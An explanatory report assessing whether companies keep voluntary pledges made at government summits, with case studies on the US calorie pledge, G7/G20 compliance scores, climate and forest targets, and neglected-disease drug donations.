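# Whether voluntary corporate pledges made at government summits are kept

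## What is a summit pledge, and what counts as keeping it?

Presidents and prime ministers often use summits to announce voluntary promises by companies, such as cutting emissions, no longer buying goods grown on cleared forest, making food healthier, investing in a region or testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangers. Findings on how often companies keep these promises vary. Sixteen American food manufacturers promised in 2010 to sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories a year by 2015, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace* (2014) put the fall at 6.4 trillion by 2012. An Australian partnership between government and the food industry set 11 targets in its first four years, but researchers found no reported action on any of them, according to the systematic review *The Effectiveness of Partnerships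 With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025). The review also covers an English programme in which about three quarters of the actions that companies reported were clearly or possibly already under way. The results differ partly because of the companies themselves and partly because evaluators use the word "kept" to mean several different things.

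A summit pledge is a voluntary promise by companies, announced at a meeting that heads of state or government convene or attend. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. A signatory is a company that has publicly agreed to a pledge. Coverage is the share of the relevant companies, output or risk that the signatories account for.

Companies choose whether to make a pledge, but a law applies to every company within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A contract is also voluntary, but it gives an identified party the right to sue, which a pledge to the public at large does not. Promises between governments, such as a line in the communiqué of the G7 (seven large advanced economies and the European Union), are more like corporate pledges, since many of them also carry no legal force. But governments can pass laws and raise taxes to carry out what they promised, while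 a company can change only its own products, spending and conduct, and whatever it can persuade suppliers to do.

Without a legal penalty, the pressure on a signatory comes from its reputation and from regulatory threat, the prospect of binding rules if a voluntary pledge fails. Signing can also relieve that pressure. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, in Food Politics' *The food industry’s trillion calorie reduction challenge, evaluated*, recalled that her first reaction to the American calorie pledge was that food companies had won good press for empty announcements before, and that "every promise helps stave off regulation". A joint pledge adds the risk of free riding, in which a company benefits from the pledge's good reputation or the lack of regulation while leaving others to carry it out.

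### One pledge from drafting to expiry

The calorie pledge, formally the Healthy Weight Commitment, is a borderline summit pledge because the White House and the First Lady backed it, rather than a gathering of leaders. It is still useful to follow because outsiders measured it unusually well.

Sixteen manufacturers, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Nestlé USA, Kellogg and Unilever, launched the initiative in October 2009. Blanchard and colleagues note that industry helped to set its scope and targets. The companies pledged that together they would sell 1 trillion fewer calories in the United States in 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by the end of 2015. Because the baseline was 2007, any fall in sales during the two years before the launch would count towards the goal.

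In May 2010, the companies signed a formal agreement with the Partnership for a Healthier America, a non-profit that grew out of Michelle Obama's campaign against childhood obesity and had her as honorary chair. The White House announced the agreement. According to the article *Partnership for a Healthier America*, the non-profit's company commitments are often negotiated one-on-one with each company.

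According to the non-profit Partnership for Healthier America's own page, *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation*, companies implemented the pledge by introducing and promoting lower-calorie products, changing recipes, and shrinking single-serve portions.

This was the first voluntary pledge that major food companies committed to have evaluated externally and independently, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet* (2013). The foundation, a health philanthropy, paid a team at the University of North Carolina to do the evaluation. It also convened outside scientists to review the design and the results, as the team explains in the Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation’s Marketplace Pledge*.

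The pledge expired at the end of 2015, and in 2016 the Partnership for a Healthier America gave the companies an award. On its page, the Partnership credits them with removing 6.4 trillion calories "by 2015", although the evaluators measured that figure for 2012. Other pledges end when they are revised. A successor with a new name replaced the Australian partnership in 2018, and such a change can leave the old targets without a final count.

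### Three tests

Delivery means that the company did what the text of the pledge says, by the date it says. Published evidence of delivery means that an outsider can confirm this from what is public. Additionality is the part of the company's conduct that would not have happened without the pledge, and in numbers it is a subtraction:

additional change = observed change − change expected without the pledge

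Nobody can observe the last term, so an evaluator has to estimate it, usually from the trend before the pledge or from companies that did not sign.

A company can keep a pledge without changing its plans. Under England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which ran from 2011 to 2015, 90 organisations signed a pledge on artificial trans fats. Researchers who read the 2015 progress reports estimated that 91% of the signatories had already removed these fats, or begun to, when the deal started. The signatories could truthfully report that they had kept the pledge, but for most of them it covered work they had already finished or begun. A pledge's depth is how far its text requires a company to depart from what it would have done anyway.

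A company can also publish good evidence that it missed its target. Walmart promised the Partnership for a Healthier America that it would cut sodium in certain packaged foods by 25% and added sugar by 10%. By December 2015 it had met the sugar target but had cut sodium by only 18%. The pledge passes the evidence test but fails the delivery test on sodium. It could still have passed the additionality test if sodium would otherwise have fallen by only, say, 10%, but it probably did not. The Global Food Research Program studied what shoppers bought at Walmart before and after the retailer began its healthier-food initiative in 2011. It found that the sodium and sugar density of packaged food fell substantially, but no more than earlier trends predicted.

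The Australian partnership, the Food and Health Dialogue, shows that a pledge can be partly delivered without any published record of action. The researchers who found no reported action had searched its website, media releases and newsletters for 2009 to 2013. But one study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues found that average sodium fell in bread, processed meat and breakfast cereals between 2010 and 2013, and that signatories' breads met the sodium target more often than other breads did. The evidence of additionality was weaker, because signatories cut sodium significantly more than companies outside the scheme only in breakfast cereals.

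### The calorie pledge by the numbers

Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, compared the sixteen companies' sales in 2007 and 2012. The companies sold 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and about 6.4 trillion fewer in 2012, a fall of 10.6%. After allowing for population growth, sales of their brands fell by 78 kilocalories per person per day, compared with 11 for other national brands and a similar amount for supermarkets' own labels. The companies met the test of delivery three years early, and they also met the test of evidence because an outside team published the result.

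The size of the success depends on the comparison. The 6.4 trillion is 6.4 times the interim goal and about 4.3 times the final one. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation announced that the companies had exceeded the 2015 pledge "by more than 400 percent", but they reached 427% of the target and so exceeded it by 327%. The final goal looks modest relative to baseline sales, because it required a cut of 2.5% over eight years.

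Ng and Popkin (2014) tested whether the pledge explained most of the fall in the signatories' calories, which was seven times the fall for rival national brands. Their paper, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, is a companion to the sales study and shares its main title. They used the purchases of households with children from 2000 to 2012, projected the 2000 to 2007 trend forward, and controlled for the recession, food prices and changes in the population. Calories bought from the signatories' brands had been falling before the pledge, and afterwards they fell by less than the trend predicted. In 2012 these households bought 42 kilocalories per person per day more from the signatories than predicted, so the additional change in the subtraction above is a shortfall of 42. Purchases from rival brands and own labels, by contrast, fell by more than expected.

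The companies therefore met the pledge several times over, but there is no sign that the pledge caused the reduction. The study is strong enough to refute the claim that the pledge removed 6.4 trillion calories, but too weak to show that the pledge slowed the decline. Blanchard and colleagues point out that it treats 2008 as the start of the pledge period, although the companies launched the initiative in late 2009 and signed the agreement in 2010. At least two of the five "post-pledge" years therefore came before the pledge existed. The sample also leaves out households without children. Finally, a straight projection assumes that each further cut is as easy as the last, which is doubtful for companies that had already reformulated their simplest products.

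### Denominator, deadline and source

A survey of English restaurants shows how the compliance rate depends on which companies are counted and what standard is applied. The Responsibility Deal included a promise to display calorie information. Researchers checked 104 large eating-out chains, 16 of which had signed, and found that 12 of the signatories displayed the information. That is 75% of the signatories but 12% of all the chains surveyed. No chain met all of the deal's recommendations on how to display calories, so the rate by that standard is zero. All three figures are correct. The first describes the signatories' behaviour, the second how much of the market the pledge reached, and the third whether any chain followed the recommendations in full.

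Free riding is hardest to see when companies share a collective target. The calorie pledge bound the sixteen companies as a group, so the published total does not show whether all of them cut calories or a few large ones made up for the rest. The pledge also had limited coverage, since the sixteen companies sold about a third of the calories on the American market, according to Nestle.

Judging a pledge before its deadline can fail a company whose work is half done or pass one whose gains later fade. In the calorie case, Ng and Popkin found that total packaged-food calories stopped falling between 2011 and 2012, and they doubted that the decline would last. The data in both evaluation papers end in 2012, so they show that the companies passed the 2015 target early, but not that sales were still that low when the deadline came.

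The source of the data matters at least as much. Self-reports are easy to collect and cover things that only the company knows, but the company chooses what to include. Public documents let outsiders check a company's progress, but only if someone publishes them. In four of the five document studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, some progress reports were missing or hard to find. A disclosure-based score uses only what companies publish and counts silence as failure. Researchers have scored AI developers this way. Such a score applies the evidence test but is often read as a measure of delivery, and the two can differ widely, as the Australian breads show. Still, a company that publishes nothing about how it kept a public promise has little reason to object to a score of zero.

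Independent measurement avoids these problems when a pledge concerns something outsiders can count, such as calories sold. But many pledges concern conduct inside the company. For example, an AI developer may pledge to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a risk threshold is reached. Anyone can check that the document exists, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the developer follows it. Some pledges therefore rely on an external auditor to check whether the company's controls exist and work.

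### The scores for G7 and G20 governments

The best-known figures on summit promises come from the University of Toronto, where the G7 Research Group has published annual compliance reports since 1996. A sister group does the same for the G20, which also includes China, India and Brazil. Their percentages can be read as the share of summit promises kept, so they need explaining before anyone compares them with companies' records.

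Analysts first extract every commitment from the communiqué. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020) defines a commitment as a discrete, specific, politically binding and collectively agreed statement of intent. Statements that use "pledge" or "will" normally qualify, while those that use "welcome" or "urge" do not. The analysts then select a small set of priority commitments and rate each member's compliance with each one over roughly the following year. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They convert the average score S to a percentage P with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1).

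The most recent G7 compliance score is 80%, up from 75% at the interim count in December, according to *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). For the G20, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives 70%, up from 64%. Both scores are close to the long-run averages. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit at Évian, puts the G7's overall figure at 78%, and *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson) gives 71% for the G20 from 2008 to 2018.

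Because a 0 converts to 50%, a government that has launched something and finished nothing gets half marks. The published percentage therefore overstates how many promises governments fully kept. Counting the individual ratings in the two reports' tables shows by how much:

| Summit | Commitments rated | Published score | Full compliance (+1) | Partial or in progress (0) | Failure (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
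| G7, Kananaskis 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% | 106 ratings (66%) | 45 (28%) | 9 (6%) |
| G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 | 13 of 174 | 70% | 135 ratings (50%) | 112 (41%) | 25 (9%) |

So members fully complied in half the cases behind the G20's 70%. Kirton and Rapson acknowledge that the scoring can also understate compliance, because a 0 covers any partial compliance, and the true degree could be well above 50%.

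The sample is not random either. The Toronto groups choose commitments to reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and prefer those a government can measurably advance within a year over slower or vaguer ones. Wording also affects the scores. Kirton and Rapson found that commitments containing a specific date scored about 15% lower than those without one, other things equal. Hudson (2015), in *Complying with Global Summit Climate Change Commitments*, reported a similar pattern in the G7's climate promises, with general commitments averaging 73.5% and those on climate finance 56%. Dawe, Noh and Ignatov (2021), in *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report*, reported that the highest score at that summit, 98%, went to a reaffirmation of the Paris climate agreement. But vague promises do not always score well, and one at the same summit to "strive" to keep markets open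 scored 56%.

The Toronto scores mix the three tests. They aim to measure delivery but rely on public evidence, and when an analyst exhausts every source and finds nothing, the manual prescribes −1, as a disclosure-based score would. The manual treats additionality inconsistently. It requires conscious new effort and gives no credit for fulfilment by chance, yet it gives full marks to a member that had done everything before the summit and has not reversed it. Kirton and Rapson's own statistics suggest caution about cause and effect. The features of summits and commitments that they studied explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance, and they concede that leaders' actions may be largely independent of their summit promises.

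Even a perfect government score would be little evidence of what companies did, because the manual defines compliance as action by national governments, such as a budget line, a new programme, a regulation or a ratified treaty. It classes responses by non-governmental actors as "second-order compliance", which is separate from the ratings. At Kananaskis, for example, the G7 promised to promote public and private investment in quantum technology, and all eight members scored 100% based on what governments did to encourage that investment. The score would have been the same if a company had announced a quantum laboratory at the summit and never built it.

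## Have firms kept their climate and forest pledges?

Where results have been counted, companies have met most of the climate targets whose deadlines have passed. But many of those targets were modest, and almost a third of the firms in the largest count stopped reporting on theirs. Companies missed the best-known forest pledges, which involved changing how their suppliers used land by 2020. Carmakers and banks have since weakened or left climate pledges years before the deadline, so it is hard to say whether they broke them.

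### Partnerships from two United Nations summits

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments encouraged public bodies, companies and charities to form voluntary partnerships to help carry out the summit's goals. More than 340 partnerships registered with the United Nations (UN). Pattberg and Widerberg (2015) reported in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* that, more than five years later, about 38% of the partnerships had little or no measurable output. Of those that did produce something, 42% were doing work not directly related to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 of the 340 (62%) were inactive, had produced nothing or were doing something other than what they had announced.

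Many of these partnerships never had the means to deliver. Pattberg and Widerberg found that only 15% showed a budget plan and about 30% seemed to have staff. These figures may somewhat understate the partnerships' resources because they rely on what was disclosed. They are also weak evidence about companies, since international organisations and state agencies led most of the partnerships.

In September 2014, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon invited leaders from government, business and civil society to a climate summit in New York and asked them for "bold announcements". Chan, Falkner and colleagues (2016), in *Effective and geographically balanced?*, followed the 52 climate actions launched there. It was too early to measure emissions, so they checked whether each action had produced the kind of output its purpose called for, a measure they call function-output fit.

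The researchers first assigned each action up to three functions from a list of twelve, such as training, raising funds or installing equipment. They then collected everything tangible the action had produced and sorted it into 26 types, including events, publications, standards and physical installations. Finally, they checked whether these outputs matched the action's functions. An action meant to train civil society groups, for example, should have produced a curriculum, training materials or training sessions. If it had produced only a technical standard, it would have an output but no fit. An action had a partial fit if its outputs matched some of its functions, and a full fit if they matched all of them.

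After just over a year, 29% of the actions had a full fit and 36% a partial one. The other 35% had produced nothing or nothing relevant. Chan and colleagues considered this encouraging, because 43% of the Johannesburg partnerships were still performing poorly after eight years. But results varied widely by field. Nearly 90% of the energy actions had a full or partial fit, while 71% of the actions on resilience, which help communities cope with climate damage, had produced no output. Two of the strong energy actions began before the summit, and the researchers asked whether the better performers were just existing initiatives that had been repackaged.

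Measuring outputs does not show whether emissions fell, whether anyone changed their behaviour or whether the work would have happened without the summit. A training manual gets the same score whether thousands of people use it or nobody does. The method also ignores the size of outputs, so a small workshop can count as fulfilling a very large ambition. Better data would have been hard to find, since only 44% of the actions had any monitoring arrangements. Just over half had a numerical target, and most of those targets did not concern emissions. Funding is closer to a measure of delivery, and only four of the 14 actions that aimed to raise or provide money had done so.

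Business organisations were again a minority, making up 11% of the nearly 1,000 participants and leading 13% of the actions. The two groups of partnerships show that many summit initiatives stall early, but evidence on whether companies keep their promises has to come from their own targets.

### A thousand corporate targets that expired in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 firms worldwide that had set emissions targets for 2020. The targets come from CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies about climate. The study includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys. It was not limited to summit pledges, but it gives a benchmark for how firms treat voluntary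 targets with deadlines.

By 2021, 633 firms (61%) had achieved their targets and 88 (8%) had reported a failure. The remaining 320 (31%) had disclosed no outcome, and Jiang and colleagues classed their targets as "disappeared". The success rate is 61% if those 320 count as failures, as in a disclosure-based score, and 88% if they are left out. Some of the 320 had promised an absolute cut in tonnes and still disclosed their emissions, so the researchers could estimate that some 63% of this group would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, the true success rate would be about 72%.

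Jiang and colleagues think the firms whose targets disappeared include some that quietly dropped a target they expected to miss and others that replaced it with a more ambitious one. Finnair shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In 2017 the airline announced that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* reports that when 2020 came, the target was absent from Finnair's financial statements, and the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. The new targets were more demanding, but they also postponed any check on the result until at least 2025.

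The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the targets that disappeared did so in 2020. Only two energy companies reported a failure, but 39% of the sector's targets disappeared, the highest share of any industry. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under closer scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, although they add that firms in other countries may be reporting lower-quality successes.

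Few outsiders noticed the failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The researchers found no significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies for the firms that failed, as a group, even though media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when firms announced the targets.

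These figures come from firms that chose to answer a questionnaire. For *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) built a separate database from the public reports of 2,986 American companies and found substantial omissions in the CDP data, especially in recent years. Firms that expect to do badly may be less willing to answer the questionnaire, which would make 61% too high for companies in general.

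### The White House pledge of 2015

The American Business Act on Climate Pledge is the closest of these cases to a pure corporate summit pledge. The Obama administration launched it in July 2015 to show business support for a strong agreement at the Paris climate conference that December. Its first 13 signatories included Apple, Google, Walmart and General Motors. By the third round of signatures, 154 companies with combined annual revenue of more than $4.2 trillion had joined, according to *White House Announces Additional Commitments to the American Business Act on Climate*.

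The common text committed signatories only to supporting an agreement in Paris. Everything measurable stood in the individual pledges, which each company wrote for itself. The White House's *American Business Act on Climate Pledge* offered sample wording such as "Reduce greenhouse gas emissions by X%" and left the number to the company. The results differed greatly in depth and in how easily anyone could check them:

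| Company | Promise | Baseline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acer America | Cut greenhouse gas emissions by 60% | 2009 | 2020 |
| American Express | Cut greenhouse gas emissions by 10% | 2011 | 2016 |
| Alcoa | Cut US greenhouse gas emissions by 50% | 2005 | 2025 |
| Amazon Web Services | Use 100% renewable energy, with 40% by the end of 2016 | None | None for the 100% |
| Airbnb | Find new ways to encourage hosts and guests to save energy | None | None |

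As with the calorie pledge, early baselines let companies count cuts they had already made. Acer had reached a 30% reduction by 2015, so it was halfway to its target when it signed. When American Express signed, its deadline was one year away and its baseline was four years old. Airbnb's promise has no number or date, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken it.

In December 2020 Bloomberg checked 187 goals that 75 large companies had set in 2015 for 2020. *Corporate America’s 2020 Climate Goals. Here’s the Results* traces such goals to the White House pledge, so this appears to be the closest available count to a final one. According to *Most Climate Change-Related Goals That Companies Pledged to Reach by 2020* (2020), a summary by the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA, companies had achieved 97 goals and were on track for 41 more, including four that belonged to Bloomberg's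 own parent company. They were not on track for 32, and Bloomberg could find no disclosed result for 17.

Bloomberg's headline figure was 138 of 187 goals, or 74%. A newsletter item carried by Energy Bulletin described all 138 as met, but companies had confirmed meeting only 52% of the goals at the time of the count. The other 22% were forecasts, though only a few weeks ahead. The count also leaves out all goals with later deadlines, such as Alcoa's for 2025, and all promises without a date.

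The benchmark study by Jiang and colleagues suggests that 74% is an ordinary result. Of the 215 American firms in its sample, 152 (71%) achieved their 2020 targets. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 74% covers goals of several kinds while the 71% covers firms with emissions targets, and some companies probably appear in both. Still, neither figure indicates that announcing a target at the White House made a company more likely to meet it.

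Bloomberg attributed the high success rate to modest goals. IBM, for instance, had met its promises to cut emissions by 35% from 2005 and to get 20% of its energy from renewable sources. L'Oréal, which set more goals, cut emissions by 60% from 2005 and stopped sending waste to landfill, but missed its goals on water, product waste and transport emissions. Disney and PwC reached some goals by buying carbon offsets, which pay for reductions elsewhere. Bloomberg's explanation is plausible for these companies but may not hold in general, since Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the firm failed to meet it.

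### How much of the reduction was additional?

Additionality is hard to judge for emissions. A company's emissions may fall because its electricity grid is getting cleaner or because it has sold a high-emitting division. Aldy and colleagues use a simple model to explain why public policy makes the problem harder.

Suppose a firm would emit 100 units if it made no effort. A government then introduces a carbon price, a charge on each unit emitted. The firm cuts emissions as long as a cut costs less than the charge, which brings emissions down to, say, 80 units. If the firm also announces a voluntary target of 80, it will meet the target, but the pledge will not have reduced emissions any further.

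If a regulation requires the firm to cut its emissions from 100 units to 80, the firm might go on to 70 because it also gains from lower emissions, for example through a better reputation or easier recruitment. The last 10 units of cuts are then additional. Without the regulation, the same gains might have led the firm to cut from 100 to 80. Voluntary effort usually achieves less after a regulation because the firm has already made some of the cheaper cuts.

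Comparing firms with and without voluntary targets does not reliably show whether the targets reduce emissions. For example, two otherwise identical firms might each emit 80 units, one facing a carbon price and the other with only a voluntary target. An analyst who ignored the carbon price would wrongly conclude from their equal emissions that targets have no effect. To get the right answer, the analyst would need to know what each firm would otherwise have emitted and what its cuts cost, which usually only the firm knows. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that achieved their targets cut emissions more than firms that failed, but this does not show what either group would have done without a target.

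Some companies explicitly make their pledges conditional on government policy. Constellation Energy, an American power company, has committed to generating only carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". If governments withdraw their support, Constellation could miss the target without breaking its pledge.

### The forest goals for 2020

Governments, companies, indigenous groups and campaigners endorsed the New York Declaration on Forests, launched at the 2014 UN summit. They aimed to at least halve the loss of natural forests by 2020 and to end it by 2030. They also backed a private-sector goal of eliminating deforestation from the production of commodities such as palm oil, soy, paper and beef by 2020. The Consumer Goods Forum, a trade body of large manufacturers and retailers, had resolved in 2010 to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020.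 That goal was looser because "net" allowed new planting in one place to offset clearing in another.

Some companies copied the goal into their own plans. In its White House pledge, for example, the label maker Avery Dennison promised to eliminate deforestation from the production of agricultural commodities by 2020, in line with the declaration. Chan and colleagues listed the declaration among the summit's initiatives with high potential to cut emissions, but warned that statements with little follow-up were unlikely to achieve that potential.

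Neither goal was met by the deadline. Forest loss had not halved, and companies were still buying commodities they could not trace to land free of recent clearing. The Consumer Goods Forum acknowledged missing its goal, and in 2020 a smaller group of its members formed the Forest Positive Coalition, which works on its members' own supply chains and with producing regions. The deadline for the declaration's 2030 goal has not yet passed.

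This pledge was not kept, but the goal was collective, like the calorie pledge, so the blame is hard to divide. Companies argued that deforestation was more complex than they had expected, and that they could not end it without farmers and governments. Greenpeace and other campaigners replied that companies had been slow to disclose their suppliers and had kept buying from groups linked to forest clearing.

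Governments' record partly supports the companies' argument. *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021) found that compliance with G7 climate commitments averaged 73%, but only 55% for those linked to forests. The forest average is close to the 50% that the Toronto scale gives for partial compliance, where work has begun but is unfinished. But weak government action does not explain why companies could not say where their goods came from. Buyers had kept a narrower promise under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which set a cut-off date for clearing and let outsiders check by satellite whether land had been cleared after it.

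### Carmakers that changed their targets

A pledge can end when a company misses the deadline, withdraws, or stays in but rewrites its own target. Carmakers have mostly rewritten their targets.

At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, governments, cities and companies signed a declaration agreeing to work towards selling only zero-emission new cars and vans in leading markets by 2035 and worldwide by 2040. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars, Jaguar Land Rover and BYD signed, but Toyota and Volkswagen, the two largest carmakers, did not.

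Several signatories also had earlier targets of their own, which they later weakened or dropped. Volvo Cars had planned to sell only fully electric cars by 2030. In September 2024 it changed this target to 90% to 100% "electrified" cars, which include plug-in hybrids that still burn petrol. Mercedes-Benz had said in 2021 that it would be ready to go all-electric by the end of the decade where market conditions allowed, but in 2024 it lowered its forecast to at most half of sales, including hybrids. Ford gave up its plan to sell only electric passenger cars in Europe by 2030.

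The companies blamed weaker demand than expected, too few charging points and the withdrawal of government incentives. The loss of incentives has become more important since the United States ended its federal tax credit for new electric cars in September 2025. Environmental groups accept that demand matters, but point out that carmakers and their trade associations lobbied for weaker emissions rules.

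None of these changes breaks the Glasgow declaration, because its first deadline is nine years away and its signatories promised only to "work towards" the goal. But the changes make companies less likely to meet the goal, because a company that sells many hybrids in 2030 will have to change its range quickly to sell none in 2035. Scoring companies only against the declaration would not reveal this until the deadline.

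### Banks that left their alliance

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative started the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 banks in April 2021, just before President Biden hosted a climate summit for world leaders. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. The alliance could check whether a bank had published targets, but the emissions depended mostly on what the banks' customers did.

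The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, in the weeks around Donald Trump's return to the presidency. Large Canadian banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming, and HSBC, UBS and Barclays left that summer. In October the members still in the alliance voted to end it as a membership body and keep its guidance on setting targets available to any bank.

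The risk of antitrust action was one of the pressures on the American banks. Republican state officials and members of Congress had argued that banks could be breaking competition law if they acted together to restrict lending to oil, gas and coal companies. Most of the banks that left said little about why and stressed that they would pursue their climate goals alone. Critics thought the legal risk was exaggerated, because each member set its own targets and made its own lending decisions. They saw the timing as a sign that the banks were giving in to political pressure.

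Wells Fargo left the alliance and, in February 2025, abandoned its goals for 2030 and 2050, citing conditions outside its control. Other banks left but kept the 2030 targets they had set as members. Outsiders can still check each of those targets in 2030 if the banks keep publishing the figures.

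## Have firms kept their health, food and investment pledges?

Outside climate policy, companies' record ranges from a pledge that drug manufacturers kept almost in full to one that an electronics company cut by about 90% within four years. Most pledges on food and farming are hard to assess because companies reported little or judged their own progress.

### Drug donations under the London Declaration

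In January 2012, 13 pharmaceutical companies joined the American and British governments, the World Bank and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation in London to announce a campaign against ten neglected tropical diseases. These infections, such as river blindness, sleeping sickness and intestinal worms, mostly affect very poor people. The World Health Organization (WHO) had just published targets for eliminating or controlling them by 2020. The Gates Foundation's *Private and Public Partners Unite to Combat 10 Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012) lists ministers and chief executives among the participants but no head of government, so the event was a borderline summit.

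The partners called their group Uniting to Combat NTDs. Their joint text, Uniting to Combat NTDs' *London Declaration on Neglected Tropical Diseases*, committed them in general terms to ensure "the necessary supply of drugs" and to give regular updates on progress. As with the White House climate pledge, the numbers stood in separate promises by each company. Uniting to Combat NTDs' *Table of Commitments* (2012) sets them out, and these are some of the main ones:

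| Company | Disease | Promise | Change from earlier donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck KGaA | Schistosomiasis (snail fever) | 250 million tablets a year, indefinitely | Up from 25 million |
| Bayer | Chagas disease | 1 million tablets a year to 2020 | Doubled |
| GlaxoSmithKline | Intestinal worms | 400 million tablets a year to 2020 | Extended |
| Johnson & Johnson | Intestinal worms | 200 million tablets a year to 2020 | Extended |
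| Novartis | Leprosy | Whatever WHO requests, to 2020 | Extended |
| MSD (Merck & Co. in the United States) | River blindness | Unlimited supply | Continued |

In a 2012 press release, *Research-based pharmaceutical industry pledges 14 billion treatments*, the industry's international federation, IFPMA, put the total pledged at 14 billion treatments over the decade, or an average of 1.4 billion a year.

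The companies kept their pledge. In 2012 they shipped 1.12 billion treatments and filled every request they received, according to *From Promises to Progress* (2013), a report by Uniting to Combat NTDs. In 2013 they shipped nearly 1.35 billion, and the group's *Delivering on Promises and Driving Progress* (2014) recorded that all ten donor companies had met or exceeded their commitments for the year. The group also published a scorecard that graded progress on each disease. In the fifth edition, part of its *Reaching a Billion*, all nine diseases that drugs can treat received the top grade for supply, which meant that companies had shipped at least 90% of the treatments requested. Annual donations had reached 1.8 billion treatments by 2016. By January 2020 the total since 2012 had passed 12 billion, according to the group's *Ten achievements of the London Declaration on Neglected Tropical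 Diseases* (2020), an average of about 1.5 billion a year and slightly more than the companies had promised.

### Requests, needs and additional tablets

Countries may request far fewer drugs than they need, because a health ministry had to find out where the infections were and raise money to distribute the treatments before ordering more. In 2012, the companies filled every request, but only 36% of the people who needed mass treatment received all the drugs they needed. GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson had together offered 600 million treatments a year against intestinal worms, but donations for this purpose came to about 238 million that year, less than half the offer. The companies still kept their promise, because countries had not requested more. As national programmes grew, average coverage for diseases fought with mass treatment rose from 37% in 2011 to 63% in 2016.

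The 100% figure also leaves out drugs that the donation programmes did not yet supply in full. Treatments for lymphatic filariasis, which causes elephantiasis, fell by 87 million in 2012. Uniting to Combat NTDs attributed about three quarters of that fall to supply problems with one drug, which delayed campaigns in India and Myanmar. Eisai had promised 2.2 billion tablets of the drug, but its main donation had not yet begun.

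The partners missed many of their goals for the diseases themselves. KFF's *Uniting To Combat Neglected Tropical Diseases Releases Progress Report On London Declaration* summarized the fourth report, which found that many deadlines had been missed, and by January 2020 the group acknowledged that it would not reach all its goals for that year. However, *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 333 diseases and injuries*, part of an international project that estimates the harm from each illness, estimated that the healthy years of life lost to the ten diseases fell 21%, from 11.4 million in 2010 to 9.0 million in 2016. The margins of error for the two years overlap widely, and the estimate does not show how much of the drop came from donated drugs.

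These missed goals count less against the drug companies than the missed forest goals do against manufacturers and retailers. Each drug company had promised only a quantity of its own product, and the wider campaign also depended on governments and donors. The signatories of the forest pledges had promised an outcome, even though it depended on thousands of farmers.

The pledge's effect on donations is less impressive than the total delivered. *Medicine donation programmes supporting the global drive to end the burden* (Bradley, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) includes a table showing that nine of the ten companies had begun giving before 2012, starting with Merck & Co. in 1987. Companies donated roughly 1 billion treatments in 2011. At that rate, they would have donated about 8 billion over the next eight years instead of 12 billion, so the pledge added an estimated 4 billion, or a third of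 the total. This estimate may be too high because some of the growth was already planned. Johnson & Johnson, for example, had raised its offer from 50 million to 200 million treatments a year in 2010. The estimate may also be too low because some of the older programmes had end dates and might have lapsed.

### Why the drug companies delivered

Tablets are easy to count, and the drugs went to identifiable recipients. WHO and national health programmes knew what they had ordered and would have noticed a missing shipment. Most companies already had the factories and agreements they needed. The partners had promised to publish their progress, and the reports compared donations with requests, so a company that fell short would have stood out.

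The terms of the pledges also made them easier to keep. Companies that agreed to meet requests did not have to ship drugs nobody could use, and some of the larger promised increases allowed for delay. Merck KGaA promised to give 250 million tablets a year but set no date for reaching that level. Nine years later, it had donated just over 1 billion tablets since 2007, far fewer than if it had reached the full rate immediately.

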